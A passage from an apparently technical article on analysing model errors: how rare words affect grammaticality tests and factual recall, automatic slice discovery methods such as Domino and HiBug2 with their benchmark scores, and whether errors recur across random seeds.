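| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 76.0% | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 73.9% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
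| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 74.5% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 75.7% | 86.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 59.1% | 58.3% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 75.3% | 77.1% | 87.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.9% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

When scored by sentence probability, the base models were only 0.6 to 2.6 points less accurate on very rare words than on common ones. The rare words made the sentences far less probable, by 2.58 log units per word on average (a factor of about 13, if the logarithms are natural). But both sentences in a pair contain rare words, so this mostly did not change which one was more probable. The template raised the base models' average accuracy from 76.8% to 79.7% and roughly halved the drop in accuracy on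 very rare words, from 1.5 points to 0.8.

The scoring method can matter much more than frequency. The instruction-tuned Gemma model scored about 30 points higher on Yes/No than on sentence probability. The smallest model in its family, Gemma 4 E4B, did little better than guessing on Yes/No, so White and Arase left it out when they used that method to compare contrasts.

### Where the losses gather

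The small overall loss combines large losses on some contrasts with gains on others. These are averages for the remaining six base models:

| Contrast | Common (Yes/No) | Rare (Yes/No) | Very rare (Yes/No) | Change | Change by sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which noun a reflexive refers to | 90.5% | 74.9% | 72.6% | −17.9 | −9.9 |
| Passive | 91.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% | −15.1 | −14.1 |
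| Missing object | 87.0% | 74.9% | 72.6% | −14.4 | −1.6 |
| Verb that can mean "cause to" | 93.1% | 91.1% | 83.9% | −9.2 | −0.1 |
| Gender of a reflexive | 97.9% | 87.7% | 89.4% | −8.5 | −7.5 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 82.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | +5.0 | +9.1 |
| All 67 contrasts | 82.0% | 80.8% | 79.2% | −2.8 | −1.5 |

The contrasts with large losses depend on what a particular word allows. "Shysters thieve" is grammatical but "Shysters chasten" is not, because "chasten" needs an object, and only someone who knows the two verbs can tell. Judging "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself", an example from the reflexive contrast, requires knowing that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun and therefore female.

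Agreement is different because the word endings show which verb form is correct. In "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes", a reader can work out that the verb needs its -s without knowing what "chafe" means. Accuracy on this contrast even improved with rarer words, probably because common words form familiar sequences that can favor the wrong verb. For example, after "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favors "have" over the correct "has".

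These results show why analysts have to sort errors by frequency and grammar together. The error rate for the passive contrast rises from 9% with common words to 24% with very rare ones, but sorting by either factor alone hides this. Sorting by frequency alone gives Yes/No error rates of 18%, 19% and 21%, which differ little. Sorting by grammar alone gives the passive contrast an error rate of 16.5%, below the average of 19%. Combining 67 contrasts with three frequency levels produces 201 cells, so most test sets would need extra items to fill them, and the analyst has to correct for more comparisons.

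Algayres and colleagues found a similar division in much smaller models, trained on 10 million words. Accuracy was lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones, by 32 points on a test of meaning, 20 on choosing the right inflection and 13 on agreement. The agreement test even included forms that never occurred in training. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that small models, after heavy compression of their weights, still write rare words that they can no longer define.

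Some of the accuracy that models lose on rarer words in FreqBLiMP is due to the test items. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 contrasts, eight of them chosen because the models did worse with rarer words. On those eight, the judges couldn't decide on 16% of the common pairs and 33% of the very rare ones, often because they didn't know the words. When they did decide, they were right on 98% of the common pairs and 88% of the very rare ones. Keeping only pairs that at least two judges got right reduced the models' accuracy loss on these contrasts from 6.7 points to 4.2. The cluster of errors is therefore real but smaller than it appears in the raw scores.

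### Comparing words of equal frequency

The two sentences in a pair can differ in word frequency as well as in grammar. In one FreqBLiMP contrast, adjectives like "tedious" are correct ("All girls are tedious to treasure") and predicates like "supposed" are incorrect. In a companion contrast, predicates like "supposed" are correct. English has few rare predicates of this type, so only about 11% of those used at the rare level were in the intended frequency range, compared with all of the adjectives like "tedious".

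With sentence-probability scoring, accuracy on the first contrast fell from 46.8% at the common level to 27.3% at the rare level, while accuracy on the companion rose from 77.5% to 90.4%. Models that simply favoured the more common word would produce both changes. With Yes/No scoring, accuracy on each contrast changed by less than four percentage points.

Algayres and colleagues prevent this with sets of four sentences. They start with two correct ones, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swap "cat" and "boat" to make two incorrect ones. Each word appears once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one, so preferring the more common word doesn't raise a model's score. On the inflection test, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.98 with sets of four and 0.56 with ordinary pairs.

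For existing test items, the equivalent is a frequency-matched comparison, in which the analyst pairs each item in a category with an item outside it that has nearly the same frequency, discards items with no partner, and compares the two groups' error rates. Matching is especially useful for irregular words, because they are often common. In *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency*, Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell (2019) measured irregularity in 28 languages by how poorly a model predicted a word's forms without having seen any of them in training. More irregular words tended to be more frequent, and the correlation was more reliable for whole lemmas than for single forms.

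Suppose a model trained on ordinary text produces these results:

| Verbs | Items | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, common | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Regular, rare | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Irregular, common | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Irregular, rare | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The overall error rate is 5.2% for regular verbs and 13% for irregular ones, a gap of about 8 points. But 90% of the irregular verbs are common, compared with 20% of the regular ones. If the irregular verbs had the same mix of common and rare verbs as the regular ones, their error rate would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, and the gap would be about 29 points. The difference in mix also makes frequency appear to matter less than it does. The error rate is 4.5% for common verbs and 6.4% for rare ones, although rarity triples the rate for regular verbs and quadruples it for irregular ones.

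The adjusted figure is based on only ten rare irregular verbs, whose true error rate could be from 12% to 74% (95% exact interval). Matching can't add items, so the analyst would need to find more rare irregular verbs, and there may not be many.

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before a language model reads it, also usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. FreqBLiMP sentences have about eight words at every level, but the average number of pieces rises from 9.7 with common words to 14.0 with very rare ones. White and Arase therefore matched common and very rare pairs that had nearly the same number of pieces. About a third of the pairs remained, and their average loss was 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the full set. The extra pieces evidently don't cause the overall loss, but the check doesn't show whether splitting one crucial verb matters.

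Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, isolated the effect of splitting. Common tokenizers build their vocabulary by adding pieces one at a time in order of a score, such as frequency, and stop at an arbitrary size. Pieces just before and just after the cutoff are therefore very similar, but the model receives the first group whole and the second split. Having a single piece for a string of characters made the string about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million weights, and up to 17 times as probable in models with under 100 million. A raw comparison of common and rare words therefore includes a tokenizer effect, at least in models of these sizes.

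Splitting words into smaller units can also help. When Algayres and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on whole words, word pieces or single characters, the character model did best on inflection and agreement, while larger units generally did better on meaning. If a plural -s is a separate piece, a model can use it even when the noun is unfamiliar, which may partly explain why models remain so accurate on agreement.

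### Rare facts in large language models

Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's factual accuracy depended strongly on how often a fact appeared in its training data. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when around 10,000 did. On a second set of questions, people who could read the relevant text did best on those with the fewest such documents, so the rarer questions weren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts.

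By early 2026, leading models had stored most of the rare facts that researchers tested, but they often failed to produce them. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models without web access. They counted a fact as stored if a model usually got it right when shown the text that leads up to it in the article. They counted it as recalled if the model usually got it right in all four of their ordinary questions, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Who played their first gig there?"). The results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro were:

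| | Most visited 20% of pages | Least visited 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, out of stored facts | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled after reasoning, out of stored facts | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Without reasoning first, the model failed to recall about 40% of the rare facts, but only 5.5% were missing from storage by this measure. The definitions exaggerate this difference, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four questions. But the same definitions apply to popular and rare facts, so they don't explain why recall is so much worse for the rare ones. The test probably understates the problem for truly obscure facts, because even its rare facts come from Wikipedia pages.

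Longer answers show a similar gap. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factual accuracy was 0.74–0.88 for popular entities and 0.50–0.63 for rare ones, depending on the kind of entity and the region. The direction of the gap can depend on the measure, however. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 had higher recall (the share of known facts it produced) for popular entities, but its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) fell from 69% for the least popular group to 62% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, while Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 9% for all groups.

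In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia argue that current evaluation practices hide failures on rare knowledge. Such failures also depend on whether the model can look things up. Models with tools score almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions meant to test memory. A cluster of errors on rare facts may therefore be large when a model answers from memory and nearly disappear when it can search.

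## Finding categories that nobody has labelled

Sorting errors by a property such as grammar or frequency works only if somebody has thought of that property and can label the test items with it. Photographs and medical scans often come with a class label and little else, and even carefully annotated text has properties that no annotator considered. Slice discovery is an automatic search for high-error categories in such data. A program groups similar items and picks out the groups with many errors. A person or another program then tries to say what the items in each group have in common.

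### Hidden stratification

A medical label often covers several conditions that look different on a scan. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, both in the centre of the lungs and towards the edge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls unrecognised subsets like these "hidden stratification". It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets and tests three ways of finding such subsets.

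In **schema completion**, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test set with them. One network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. When a radiologist subdivided the fractures, the rate was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. About seven of the roughly 12 fractures the network missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The method depends on the expert thinking of the right subclasses.

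In **error auditing**, the expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist auditing a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains, 0.77 for cases without and 0.87 overall. If all three figures used the same comparison images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, so something in the calculation must have differed. The gap between cases with and without drains is still large, and it matters because an untreated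 pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

The third method is **clustering**. The researchers took the network's internal representation of each pneumothorax image and applied k-means, which divides points into k groups around k centres. They compared a group with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error group showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so someone comparing the two groups could well have spotted the pattern. The same procedure failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, although the network was much better at recognising images with hardware (AUC 0.98) than those with degenerative joint disease (0.76).

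### How Domino forms its groups

K-means on a network's representations takes no account of errors until the groups exist. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use the errors to form the groups as well:

1. **Embed the items.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, with similar lists for similar items. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a bird lies near the words "a photo of a bird".
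2. **Form groups.** A mixture model treats every item as coming from one of several groups. Each group has a size, a region of the embedding space, a typical mix of gold labels and a typical mix of model predictions.
3. **Rank the groups** by error rate.
4. **Describe them.** The program looks for phrases whose text embeddings match the group's images.

In the second step, the program chooses the groups that maximise

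Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where Sⱼ is group j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, gold label and prediction for item i. It starts with rough groups, calculates how probable it is that each item belongs to each group, re-estimates the groups from those probabilities, and repeats.

Suppose a network learned to detect birds from photographs in which they usually appear against the sky, and it now detects birds in empty skies. Clustering the photographs by their embeddings alone might put all the sky photographs in one group, where the correct predictions would lower the error rate. Clustering that also uses labels and predictions can put the empty skies that the network misclassifies as "bird" in a separate group.

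γ controls how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose the network calls an image of empty sky "bird", and the image lies equally close to two groups of the same size with the same mix of gold labels. "Bird" makes up 80% of the predictions in the first group and 20% in the second. With γ = 1, the odds are 4 to 1 that the image belongs to the first group. With γ = 10, they are about a million to 1 (4¹⁰). A very high γ therefore sorts images almost entirely by the network's prediction, and the images in a group may have little else in common.

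A group whose typical label is "no bird" and whose typical prediction is "bird" has a high error rate by construction, so that rate isn't enough to call it an error cluster. Someone still has to name a property of the images, such as "empty sky", and measure the network's error rate on all the images that have it.

### Tags first, groups second

Naming the property that a group of errors shares can be the hardest part. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, criticize methods like Domino for often producing incoherent groups, and cite automatic descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". They instead tag every image first and then search for combinations of tags with low accuracy, so each group comes with a description.

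GPT-4 proposes the attributes by comparing pairs of images from the dataset and by suggesting features that could make two similar classes easy to confuse. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including its sharpness and lighting. GPT-4 then gives every image one tag per attribute from a fixed list.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 attributes of four tags each, there are 1,140 ways to choose three attributes and 64 ways to fill them in, or 72,960 combinations. But "white teddy bear indoors" can't contain more images than "white teddy bear", so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the program can skip every longer combination that includes it. For groups of four attributes, the search was about 510 times faster than checking each combination separately.

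Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2 on ResNet18, a small network that classified five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They counted a combination of three tags as an error slice if the network's accuracy on images with those tags was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy, and found 1,086 such slices. One contained white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the network had trouble distinguishing from polar bears.

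That failure is believable, but it is hard to believe there are 1,086 separate ones. Many of the combinations must share most of their images, and some would pass the threshold by chance. In a later experiment, ResNet18's accuracy on this task was 78%. At that accuracy, ten randomly chosen images would include at least five errors, enough to qualify, about 5% of the time. Nearly 500 of every 10,000 combinations of ten images would therefore qualify by chance, so a search like this needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

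The repair test is better evidence that the groups contain useful information. The researchers added 500 training images, chosen from the groups with the lowest accuracy, and retrained the network. Accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, averaged over five runs. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%, so choosing the images by group added 2.2 points. The test doesn't show which of the 1,086 groups were real.

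### Searching for compact groups

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for one group at a time and make its coherence part of the calculation. They connect each item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then give each item i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

while keeping the total weight below a chosen share of the dataset. Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on item i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum is large when the chosen items have high losses, and the second is large when they are neighbours. If λ is zero, the method simply picks the worst individual failures, which usually show no pattern. To find a second group, the analyst removes the first and runs the search again.

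A network that detects blond hair correctly identified 76.4% of the blond people in a set of celebrity portraits, but only 33.8% of those in the group that the search found. A random sample from that group contained only men. On driving scenes, where the task was to locate pedestrians and traffic lights, the groups that the search found consisted of pictures taken at night. Domino can't handle that task because it needs predicted class probabilities, while the search needs only a loss.

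The method also works on text. One model recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the group the method found. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare ten comments from the group with ten other toxic comments, then checked its answer themselves. They concluded that the group mostly contained comments with a positive attitude towards minorities, which the model tended to classify as harmless. This explanation is plausible, but it needs testing on toxic comments chosen for that attitude alone.

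### Groups of sentences and groups of mistakes

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) adapts Domino's mixture model for text classifiers and adds 38 features that a program can detect, such as negation, passive voice and sentence length. After forming the groups, the program tests which features are unusually common in each group.

The method also separates confident errors from narrow ones. Suppose a model gives an ungrammatical sentence a 0.9 probability of being grammatical. Subtracting the predicted probabilities from the correct ones (0 for "grammatical" and 1 for "ungrammatical") gives −0.9 and 0.9. If the model had predicted 0.55 instead, the differences would be −0.55 and 0.55. A mixture model that includes these differences can put the two kinds of error in different groups. In one example, a classifier accepted several sentences with misplaced prepositions,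 including "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on."

To test whether a method can recover a feature, Hua and colleagues mix misclassified sentences that have the feature with an equal number of random sentences. This is far easier than the real task, because half the data belongs to the failing group, while in practice that share might be 1%.

Language models can now write the error descriptions. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, give an analyst model the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer where one exists, and correct answers from other models. The analyst model breaks the solution into steps, finds the first major mistake and gives it a short label. A language model then sorts the labels into broader categories over several rounds and assigns each error to one. The researchers applied this method to 7,049 wrong answers, about a tenth of the failures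 of 83 models on 35 datasets.

The result was 17 categories, which covered about 95% of the errors. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by answers that left out something the question required. On three benchmarks meant to test reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors, such as miscalculations and missing elements, had little to do with reasoning.

Another language model checked the assignments. Given each error with its assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is lenient because guessing would score 50%, and a roughly suitable category will usually beat a random one even when a third would fit better. More convincing evidence comes from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the method's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors was similar to one that the benchmark's creators had made by hand.

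Unlike the other methods, ErrorMap groups mistakes by kind, as the hand-made error taxonomies do, instead of grouping inputs. An analyst can still use its results to look for an error cluster. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues divided the MMLU-Pro errors by subject, they found surprisingly many factual errors in health questions, more than in history. The next step would be to compare the models' factual accuracy on all the questions in both subjects, including those they got right.

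### Scoring the methods on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the categories on which a real model fails, so researchers usually test slice discovery by creating a failing category and checking whether the method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice:

- **Rare slices:** a subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class in the data.
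- **Correlation slices:** the class usually appears with something else, such as birds with sky, so the model may fail when the two come apart.
- **Noisy-label slices:** up to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong.

Some tests use a model trained on the altered data. This is realistic, but such a model may also fail on other categories, and a method that found one of those would get no credit. Other tests therefore simulate the model's answers, with errors outside the planted slice scattered at random.

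The method ranks the items in each discovered group by how strongly they belong to it. The main score, precision at 10, is the share of the top ten that come from the planted slice. Every test contained at least one planted slice. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

Yu and colleagues used 886 publicly available tests from the same project. Their compactness search had the highest precision at 10 for all three kinds of slice:

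| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness search | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss in the embedding space, and PlaneSpot takes errors into account when it clusters items.

A group can have a good top ten and still be mostly unrelated items. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, therefore also report what share of the whole group belongs to the planted slice. These are their results for ordinary networks, with precision at 10 first and the share of the whole group second:

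| Test | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on the wrong background | 53% / 5% | 25% / 25% | 5% / 5% |
| Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 61% / 49% | 60% / 58% | 25% / 10% |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 75% / 58% | 40% / 34% | 7% / 11% |
| Adding two handwritten digits | 44% / 14% | 55% / 55% | 0% / 1% |

On the bird test, about half of Domino's top ten images belonged to the planted slices, but only a twentieth of the images in the full groups did. A person who looked at just the top ten would be badly misled about the rest. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. HiBug2 did better than Domino on the digits and much worse on the cats and dogs, while Spotlight scored far lower here than in the larger benchmark.

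CB-SLICE, the new method in the paper, scored 83–100% on precision at 10 and 66–95% on the share of the whole group when the two parts of the network it examines were trained together. It works only with a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE groups errors by the concepts involved. This gives it two advantages in these tests: its list of concepts includes planted properties such as the bird's background and the hair colour, and it groups only wrong answers, among which a failing slice is already overrepresented.

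Planted slices can't show whether an unexpected finding is right. In the digits test, CB-SLICE found a group of images in which the network read a 3 on the right as a 2. This group matched no planted slice, so finding it did not raise the method's score. Konforti and colleagues judged such groups only by looking at examples.

### Properties that the embedding hides

Many planted slices involve properties that image embeddings represent fairly well, such as hair colour and background. Grouping by embedding is unlikely to reveal a property that the embedding doesn't represent. For example, the hiragana spelling of a Japanese verb doesn't show which conjugation class it belongs to, so an embedding made from the spelling would put *taberu* close to *shaberu* even though they belong to different classes.

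Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that a network's embeddings may leave out differences in image quality that cause some failures, because training encourages the network to ignore variation that doesn't help with the diagnosis, such as differences between X-ray machines. They therefore describe each image by its frequencies instead of its embedding. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to sharp edges and grain. They measure the average strength of each frequency and group images whose frequency profiles have a similar shape.

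Performance varied more between the frequency groups than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and sick patients, sometimes almost twice as much, so the profiles carry information about where the network fails. For fluid around the lungs in one hospital dataset, AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86 for every group defined by age, sex or camera position, but only 0.645 for the worst frequency group.

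That last group probably isn't a coherent category. Its AUC is 0.190 below the dataset's overall figure of 0.835, and the paper reports exactly the same drop elsewhere for the dataset's "outliers". Halimi and colleagues formed the outlier group by merging every cluster with fewer than ten images, so its members have unusual profiles that aren't necessarily similar. On another hospital's images, the outliers had a higher AUC than average for two of the three conditions. Unusual frequencies may be a useful warning sign, but they don't always mean worse performance. The researchers also didn't run Domino or a similar method on the same images, which would have tested their claim that embeddings hide the problem.

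*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that learns from a small set of images with recorded details, such as age and image quality, to estimate those details for other images. Li, Li and colleagues compared CAPRA's groups with the recorded property on which performance varied most. For photographs of the retina, that property was age, and CAPRA's groups agreed with it for 83% of images, compared with 38% for clusters based on the images alone. For skin lesions, the property was the lesion's place on the body, and the figures were 82% and 29%.

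CAPRA should do well on this measure because it learned to estimate the properties that the test checks. On chest X-rays it still did slightly worse than image-only clusters, 70.5% against 72.2%. Like schema completion, it can only find failures related to properties that somebody chose to record. The low agreement of the image-only clusters is more important, because an analyst who used them to audit the retina or skin model would probably not have discovered that age or body location were relevant.

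### Checking groups on fresh data

A search for high-error groups will find some by chance, so their error rates have to be checked on items not used in the search. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of Domino to one part of their data and measured accuracy within each group on another. They left the gold labels out of the mixture model so that it could assign new images to groups without them.

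In one experiment, researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and made both more common in images of patients with an enlarged heart. The analyst knew about the lines but not the tag. Comparing accuracy on images with and without the lines missed most of the difference, because the tag had a much larger effect. The groups Domino found revealed that difference, although Domino had no information about either mark.

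On unaltered X-rays, accuracy was below 60% for some groups and around 90% for most. Accuracy varied much less between groups based on recorded details such as age and sex. The most extreme result came from photographs of skin lesions, where the network correctly classified only 5% of a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions.

For accuracy to be that low, the network must have misclassified at least 680 of the benign lesions as malignant. The mixture model uses the network's predictions, and Bissoto and colleagues gave them a high weight in this experiment (γ = 50). Malignant lesions are rare, so most lesions that a network classifies as malignant can easily be false alarms. A group made up of lesions predicted to be malignant would therefore have low accuracy in any new sample, even if the lesions looked nothing alike. Groups based on age or sex aren't formed using the network's predictions,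 so comparing the size of the gaps isn't entirely fair.

The groups matched visible features such as the lesions' colour and size, which suggests that they weren't based on predictions alone. But dividing the lesions directly by those features didn't produce gaps of the same size. New data can confirm that a group has a high error rate without showing whether the cause is a property of the images or the way the program formed the group.

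### What people conclude from the groups

Somebody has to describe a group in words before anyone can act on it. A company can't collect more photographs of "group 7" until it knows that the group shows, for example, stop signs in snow. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people's descriptions were correct. Fifteen participants looked at groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, and described where they thought the model did badly. Domino and PlaneSpot produced 40 of these groups. For comparison, participants also saw random selections of misclassified images.

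The participants wrote 180 hypotheses. For each one, the researchers used CLIP to find new images that seemed to fit the description and kept up to 40 that did. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was lower than its accuracy on the object in general by more than a set margin, such as 20 points.

Participants were more likely to form a correct hypothesis when they saw groups from Domino or PlaneSpot than when they saw random errors. The methods did not help every time, though, and participants who saw the same group often described it differently. The number of images in a group that matched a participant's description had no significant relationship to whether the hypothesis was correct, although earlier researchers had often treated a group as a success if most of its images fitted one description.

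A coherent group of errors can mislead. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in all weather, including 40 of 400 signs in snow. A program that groups similar errors might show 20 of those 40. Every image would match "stop signs in snow", which could suggest that the model does worse in snow. But its miss rate is the same in other weather, and the group leaves out the 360 snowy signs that the model detected.

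Johnson and colleagues' check is itself uncertain. With 40 images and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so a hypothesis close to a 20-point threshold could pass or fail by chance. They measured general accuracy on the 100 images that best matched "a photo of" the object, and if such typical photographs are easier than average, some gaps will look too large. Even so, collecting 40 new images for each description takes little work compared with retraining a model to fix a problem it doesn't have.

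## Whether the same errors return with a new random seed

A high error rate in one category may come from the task and the training data, or only from the particular trained model that the analyst tested. Retraining with a new random seed helps distinguish these explanations. But researchers who say that errors persist across seeds may mean that the same category has a high error rate in every run, that the model gets the same items wrong, or that it gives the same wrong answers.

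### Categories, items and answers

Each of these claims needs its own measure:

- **Category persistence:** calculate the category's error rate separately for every run and report the lowest and highest. The cluster persists if the category meets the definition of an error cluster in every run.
- **Item persistence:** take the items that one run gets wrong and find the share that another run also gets wrong. This share is the repeat rate.
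- **Answer persistence:** take the items that both runs get wrong and find the share on which they give the same wrong answer.

Suppose two runs of a model that forms English past tenses each make eight errors on 200 verbs, an overall error rate of 4%. Four of each run's errors are on different regular verbs. The other four are among the test set's eight irregular verbs:

| Verb | Gold label | Run 1 | Run 2 |
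|---|---|---|---|
| bring | brought | brang | bringed |
| fly | flew | flied | flewed |
| drink | drank | drinked | drank |
| teach | taught | teached | taught |
| catch | caught | caught | catched |
| swim | swam | swam | swimmed |
| grow | grew | grew | grew |
| hide | hid | hid | hid |

Both runs get four of the eight irregular verbs wrong, so the errors recur in the same category. Two verbs, "bring" and "fly", are wrong in both runs, which is the average overlap expected if each run had failed on four verbs at random. The runs also give different wrong forms of these two verbs.

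These runs overlap on two verbs, whereas eight random errors per run among 200 verbs would overlap on only 0.32 verbs on average. The whole excess comes from the shared category, so an analyst has to compare items within that category to tell whether particular items persist. An analyst who ignored the categories could easily conclude that they do.

An operator could run both models and have a person check any verb on which they disagree. This would catch every error in the table, but it would miss "bringed" if both runs had written it.

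### How often the same items fail

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, an early Transformer language model, and fine-tuned each one (trained it further for one task) on the MNLI dataset. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

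Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's 9,815 standard test pairs. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. A typical copy made about 1,570 errors, so about a third of its errors were on pairs that every copy got wrong.

On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs and different labels to the other 6.9%. At most half of the disagreements, or 3.45% of all pairs, can be cases where the first copy was wrong and the second was right. With an error rate of 16%, at least 78% of one copy's errors therefore recurred in another, compared with the 16% expected if the errors were unrelated.

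Some of these errors recur because the gold labels are doubtful. One of the 526 premises gives a figure for empty hospital beds, and its hypothesis adds "said the report". The pair is labeled "implies" even though the premise mentions no report. The copies also share pretrained weights, which may make them more alike than models trained separately from the start.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They report how often two runs give the same answer and how often they give the same right answer. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of items on which both make the same mistake, and dividing that by the error rate gives the repeat rate. These are four tasks with two possible answers each, so item and answer persistence can't differ:

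| Task | Error rate | Both runs wrong | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 15.0% | 12.3% | 83% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 5.5% | 3.9% | 71% |
| Whether a word has the same meaning twice (WiC) | 31.6% | 21.1% | 67% |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 26.8% | 10.6% | 40% |

If errors were unrelated between seeds, the repeat rate would be close to the error rate. The repeat rate was higher than that on all four tasks, but by much less on COPA than on the others. COPA accuracy also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of nearly 13 points.

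Models trained from scratch agree less closely. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. But the models' answers to multiple-choice science questions had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

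*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with five of these seeds. After training, the models' predictions were fairly close on common words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, their predictions were further apart than before training, when every model gave all words nearly equal probability. This suggests that a single run is a poor guide to how other runs will handle rare words, although these differences don't measure errors.

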